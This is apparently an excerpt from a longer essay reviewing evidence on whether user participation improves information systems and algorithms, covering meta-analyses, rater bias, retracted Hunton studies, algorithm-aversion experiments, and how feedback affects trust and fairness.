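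A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and squaring it gives the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for. With a correlation of 0.2, that share is 0.2² = 0.04, or 4 per cent. This is a small effect, but it can still matter. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56 per cent of projects with above-average participation will have above-average success, compared with 44 per cent of those with below-average participation.

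Reviews published in 1981 and 1995 each found a positive link between participation and system success in only about a third of studies. Later reviews were more favourable. *The effect of user engagement on system success* (Hwang and Thorn, 1999) pooled 25 studies and found that participation correlated moderately with system quality, use, user satisfaction and benefits to the organisation, but only minimally with benefits to individual users. *Involvement*, this literature's term for feeling that a system is important and personally relevant, generally had a stronger link with success than participation did.

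Jun He and William King's larger synthesis, *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (2008), covers 82 studies. It describes participation as "minimally-to-moderately beneficial", with stronger effects on attitudes and behaviour than on productivity. He and King suggest that the effect on attitudes may largely be due to academics and consultants promoting participation so heavily. They advise organisers to choose a method that suits their goal. Participation meant to win acceptance should make the system matter to people personally, while participation meant to raise productivity should give developers knowledge they lack about the work.

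*A New Look at the Relationship between User Involvement in Systems Development* (Harris and Weistroffer, 2009) reviewed 28 studies and reported the results of each. The table gives some of the correlations with participation.

| Who answered | Measure of success | Correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and managers in 78 companies | Satisfaction with accounting systems | 0.35 | 13% |
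| 172 managers and users | User satisfaction | 0.57 | 33% |
| 147 users and 17 project managers | User satisfaction | 0.32 | 10% |
| The same 164 people | Effect on users' jobs | 0.61 | 37% |
| 72 project managers | Completion of the project as planned | 0.36 | 13% |

Harris and Weistroffer concluded that participation is clearly important, since all but one of the 28 studies reported more success with it. However, they accepted each study's own conclusion, sometimes too readily. For example, they counted a 1996 experiment in which 60 students worked on a prototype as supportive. According to the figures they give, participation had no statistically significant effect on use, resistance or satisfaction across the whole group (p = 0.71, 0.89 and 0.20), though it did have an effect among students with relevant expertise.

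Abelein and Paech (2013), in *Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success*, drew on 86 studies and separated what users did from what people thought and felt. In 50 studies, correlations between success and activities such as taking part in design or talking to developers ranged from −0.47 to 0.69. In 31 studies, correlations between success and attitudes and beliefs, including involvement, ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Correlations with finishing on time and within budget were especially inconsistent, ranging from −0.47 to 0.51. Participation takes time and staff, so it may delay some projects, but it may save others from expensive mistakes.

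In a shorter article on the same research, *Does Involving Users in Software Development Really Influence System Success?*, Abelein, Sharp and Paech (2013) counted 133 links, of which 92 per cent were positive. They encouraged practitioners to involve users as much as possible. The evidence is weaker than this advice suggests, because they counted only statistically significant correlations. If the true correlation were 0.1 and every study surveyed 50 people, about one study in ten would find a significant result. About 96 per cent of those results would be positive, and each would be at least 0.28 in size, almost three times the true correlation. A reviewer who saw only these studies would find nearly unanimous support for an effect and overestimate its size.

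### When the same person rates participation and success

In many of these surveys, the same person rated both how much users had taken part and how well the system had turned out. Some people give high ratings to everything. If this habit accounts for a fifth of the variation in each rating, the two ratings will have a correlation of 0.2 even if participation has no effect on success.

A 1999 study by Foster and Franz, included in Harris and Weistroffer's review, suggests that this is a real problem. Foster and Franz asked both users and systems analysts how involved the users had been. Users' ratings of their own involvement correlated highly with their acceptance of the system, but the analysts' ratings of the same users did not. Users also thought they had been more involved than the analysts did. Foster and Franz concluded that users' own sense of involvement is what matters. That could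 be right, but satisfied users may also remember having had more influence than they did.

Researchers can avoid this bias by measuring success with data from another source. Lynch and Gregor (2004) used units sold and market share to measure the success of 38 decision-support programs sold to farmers. Users had influenced the design of all but one of the most successful programs, but had little or no influence on the least successful. More than half of the unsuccessful programs worked reasonably well technically, so users may have helped mainly by telling developers what farmers would buy. However, most of the information about participation came from interviews with managers and developers, who presumably knew which programs had sold well.

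Sales figures also can't show whether participation caused a project's success or failure, because a promising project may attract users who want to take part, and a failing one may bring them in as a last resort. Random assignment solves this problem, and two studies seem at first to provide it. *Effects of User Participation in Systems Development* (Hunton and Beeler, 1997) reported a 19-month experiment with 516 accounting staff. One group influenced the design of a new program, another voiced opinions without influence, and a third had no say. Both groups with a voice developed better attitudes than the third, but only the group with influence reduced late payments more than the third did. *Effects of the User Participation Process and Task Meaningfulness* (Hunton and Price, 1997) reported that 144 data-entry clerks produced more work when they had more say over a new input screen.

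These designs are worth copying, but it would be unwise to rely on the results. In 2014, Bentley University, where James Hunton had been a professor, concluded that he had fabricated data in two later papers. Journals have since retracted more than 30 of his articles. Three Hunton experiments are the clearest evidence in Harris and Weistroffer's review that participation improves people's work.

Other studies that measured performance are less encouraging. *Participative Design of Strategic Decision Support Systems* followed managers before, during and after the introduction of a system that some of them had helped to design. Participation had some effect on their attitudes, but no measurable effect on how much they used the system or on the quality of their decisions.

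*Influence of user participation on DSS use and decision accuracy* (Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes, 2002) compared two versions of a forecasting program in a laboratory. One let people change how the screen looked and choose the forecasting model, while the other chose the best model for them. People who made these choices were much more satisfied and altered only 15.6 per cent of the program's forecasts, compared with 36.6 per cent in the other group. But they picked a poor model about half the time, and overall their final forecasts were slightly less accurate. Those who picked a model close to the best did much better than the group with no choice. A developer could offer only good models, which would prevent the worst mistakes but leave most of the power with whoever selected them.

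### A little control over an algorithm

Experiments with algorithms measure more directly how control affects people's behaviour. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how real high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

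In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32 per cent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, and 73 per cent when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts. In the second experiment, with 816 people, the researchers varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Permitted adjustment | Share choosing the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
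|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |
| Up to 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
| Up to 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |

People wanted some control, but the amount didn't seem to matter much to them. Those who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts and earned larger bonuses, because more of them used the model and it was better at the task than they were. If the model had been worse than its users, a small amount of control could have made their forecasts less accurate by persuading them to use it. An employer could exploit this by letting staff make trivial adjustments to a system so that they accept it even when they have good reason to reject it.

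Adjusting a forecast is also different from helping to design the model behind it. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, compared the two with 157 students forecasting share prices. The algorithm was chosen by 44 per cent of students who had no influence over it, 69 per cent of those who could adjust its forecasts by up to €5, and 58 per cent of those who could decide how heavily it weighed investors' mood. The researchers concluded that influence over the design is less effective than adjusting the forecasts. But with only about 50 students in each group, chance could easily explain the gap between 58 per cent and either of the other figures.

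Workers outside a laboratory were harder to persuade. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2021) tested an algorithm that recommended which drinks to stock in vending machines around Tokyo. The algorithm increased revenue in simulations, but according to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), it did not in the field experiment, because workers mostly ignored it. They followed it slightly more often when it took account of their own sales forecasts.

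An earlier summary, HKUST (2022), reports that workers said they ignored the algorithm's recommendations mainly because following them took extra work. High-performing workers were more likely than others to ignore the algorithm at first, but more likely to follow it once it included their forecasts. Perhaps they thought it had been missing something they knew. But if workers ignore a recommendation because restocking a machine takes too long, they need a lighter workload more than a say in the recommendation.

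A more recent field experiment found that staff input can improve results as well as compliance. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview in the journal *Management Science*, describes how Kesavan and others (2025) let staff at a US chain of car-parts shops adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. Profits rose by 4.92 per cent on average. The adjustments helped most for products with high margins or little sales history, where staff were more likely to know something missing from the data. The researchers also warn against judging such a system by forecast accuracy alone, because underestimating demand for an expensive part can cost a shop far more than making the same error on a cheap one.

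### When giving feedback lowers trust

Taking part can also make people less positive about a system, so organisers cannot assume they know the direction of the bias in their surveys. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) studied people using a simulated system that detected objects in photographs. Participants who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved in response.

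*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments in which the same researchers repeated and extended this work. In the first, some people corrected the boxes that the system drew around objects, while others only marked whether it had identified an object correctly. People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and judged it less accurate. Believing that it was learning from their feedback made no significant difference.

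In the other two experiments, software identified the topic of a text, and people gave feedback by changing the list of words most relevant to that topic, which is partly a matter of opinion. This feedback had no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected the two kinds of feedback to have different effects, because redrawing a box corrects a mistake, whereas people who change a list of words are bringing the system's output closer to their own opinion. The explanation is plausible, but pictures and text differ in other ways too, so a better test would compare objective and subjective feedback on the same material.

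The system's accuracy stayed constant in all three experiments, but participants in the photograph experiment thought it was getting worse and those in the text experiments thought it was getting better. Asking either group whether their feedback had improved the system would therefore not have shown whether it had.

### Whether lay corrections make a model fairer

Researchers can also retrain a model on people's corrections and measure the effect. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022), users without technical training changed how much weight a loan model gave to facts about applicants. Their combined changes made the model fairer on disparate impact, a measure of how often different groups receive a favourable decision, although some individuals' changes made it less fair.

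*Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) used more data and more measures. The researchers showed 58 people recruited online the predicted outcomes of 1,000 loan applications. Participants chose which ones to examine, marked decisions as fair or unfair, and could change the weight of each fact. The researchers then retrained the model on everyone's feedback and also built a separate model for each person. They tested these models on 30,000 applications kept out of the training data, using seven measures of fairness. In a second study, 66 people could see how their feedback was affecting fairness as they worked. Overall, the corrections had mixed effects.

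A lower score on one of these measures doesn't prove that the participants were wrong. Taka and colleagues asked for their views partly because experts can't agree on which measure to use, so it would be odd to judge their answers by one of those measures alone. Researchers could also show new people two decisions on each application, one from the original model and one from the retrained model, and ask which is fairer without revealing which model made which. They would still need to report error rates for each group, since people looking at single cases could easily miss a pattern.

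Combining everyone's feedback in one model can hide disagreement. If half the participants want age to count for more and half want it to count for less, their corrections may cancel out and leave the model almost unchanged. The separate models would reveal the disagreement, but a bank can't assess each applicant with a single participant's preferred model. It would need an aggregation rule or some other way to choose between the participants' views.

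### When people are happier but the system is no better

Greater satisfaction among participants can be a real benefit even if the system makes as many mistakes as before, as long as the satisfied people are the ones who live with the results. If two input screens are equally fast and accurate, a company should use the one its clerks prefer. Harris and Weistroffer make a similar point about systems that accomplish the same tasks. The argument is much weaker for a welfare score, because a caseworker may be happy with a model that is easy to use even though the people it wrongly selects for investigation are unhappy with it.

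Greater satisfaction can also reflect a gain in legitimacy, since people may have better reason to accept a decision they had a share in making. On the normative argument for participation, this gain would be worthwhile even if accuracy stayed the same. But evidence of the gain should come from the record of decisions, because people can feel that a system includes human judgment without having any influence over it. In an experiment by Greiner and others (2025), participants estimating Airbnb prices relied more on an algorithm's advice when the researchers described the algorithm as incorporating human expertise. A company could get a similar effect by publicizing its user panel, regardless of what the panel had achieved.

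Extra trust can still benefit people. In a 2025 field experiment by Yang and others, also in the *Management Science* issue, a human adviser's involvement made customers more willing to follow an AI system's investment advice, especially on riskier investments. This did not improve the advice, but customers were better off because they followed it more. With poor advice, the same trust would have cost them money. So an organisation should find out whether its system works well before treating rising trust as good news.

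Rising satisfaction is a warning sign when the record shows no important changes or when people outside the project are being harmed more. Satisfaction may also fall because participants have learned something true, as when one of the food charity's volunteers learned what its staff's priorities were.

The city could test its panel's approval by sending every member the full record of what happened to their suggestions and then repeating the survey. Honeycutt and colleagues cite psychological research in which people trusted a decision-maker more if it considered their input and less if it ignored them. A city that had rejected the panel's most important suggestions would have a reason not to send the record. It should therefore agree to the second survey before the panel first meets and have someone outside the project run it.
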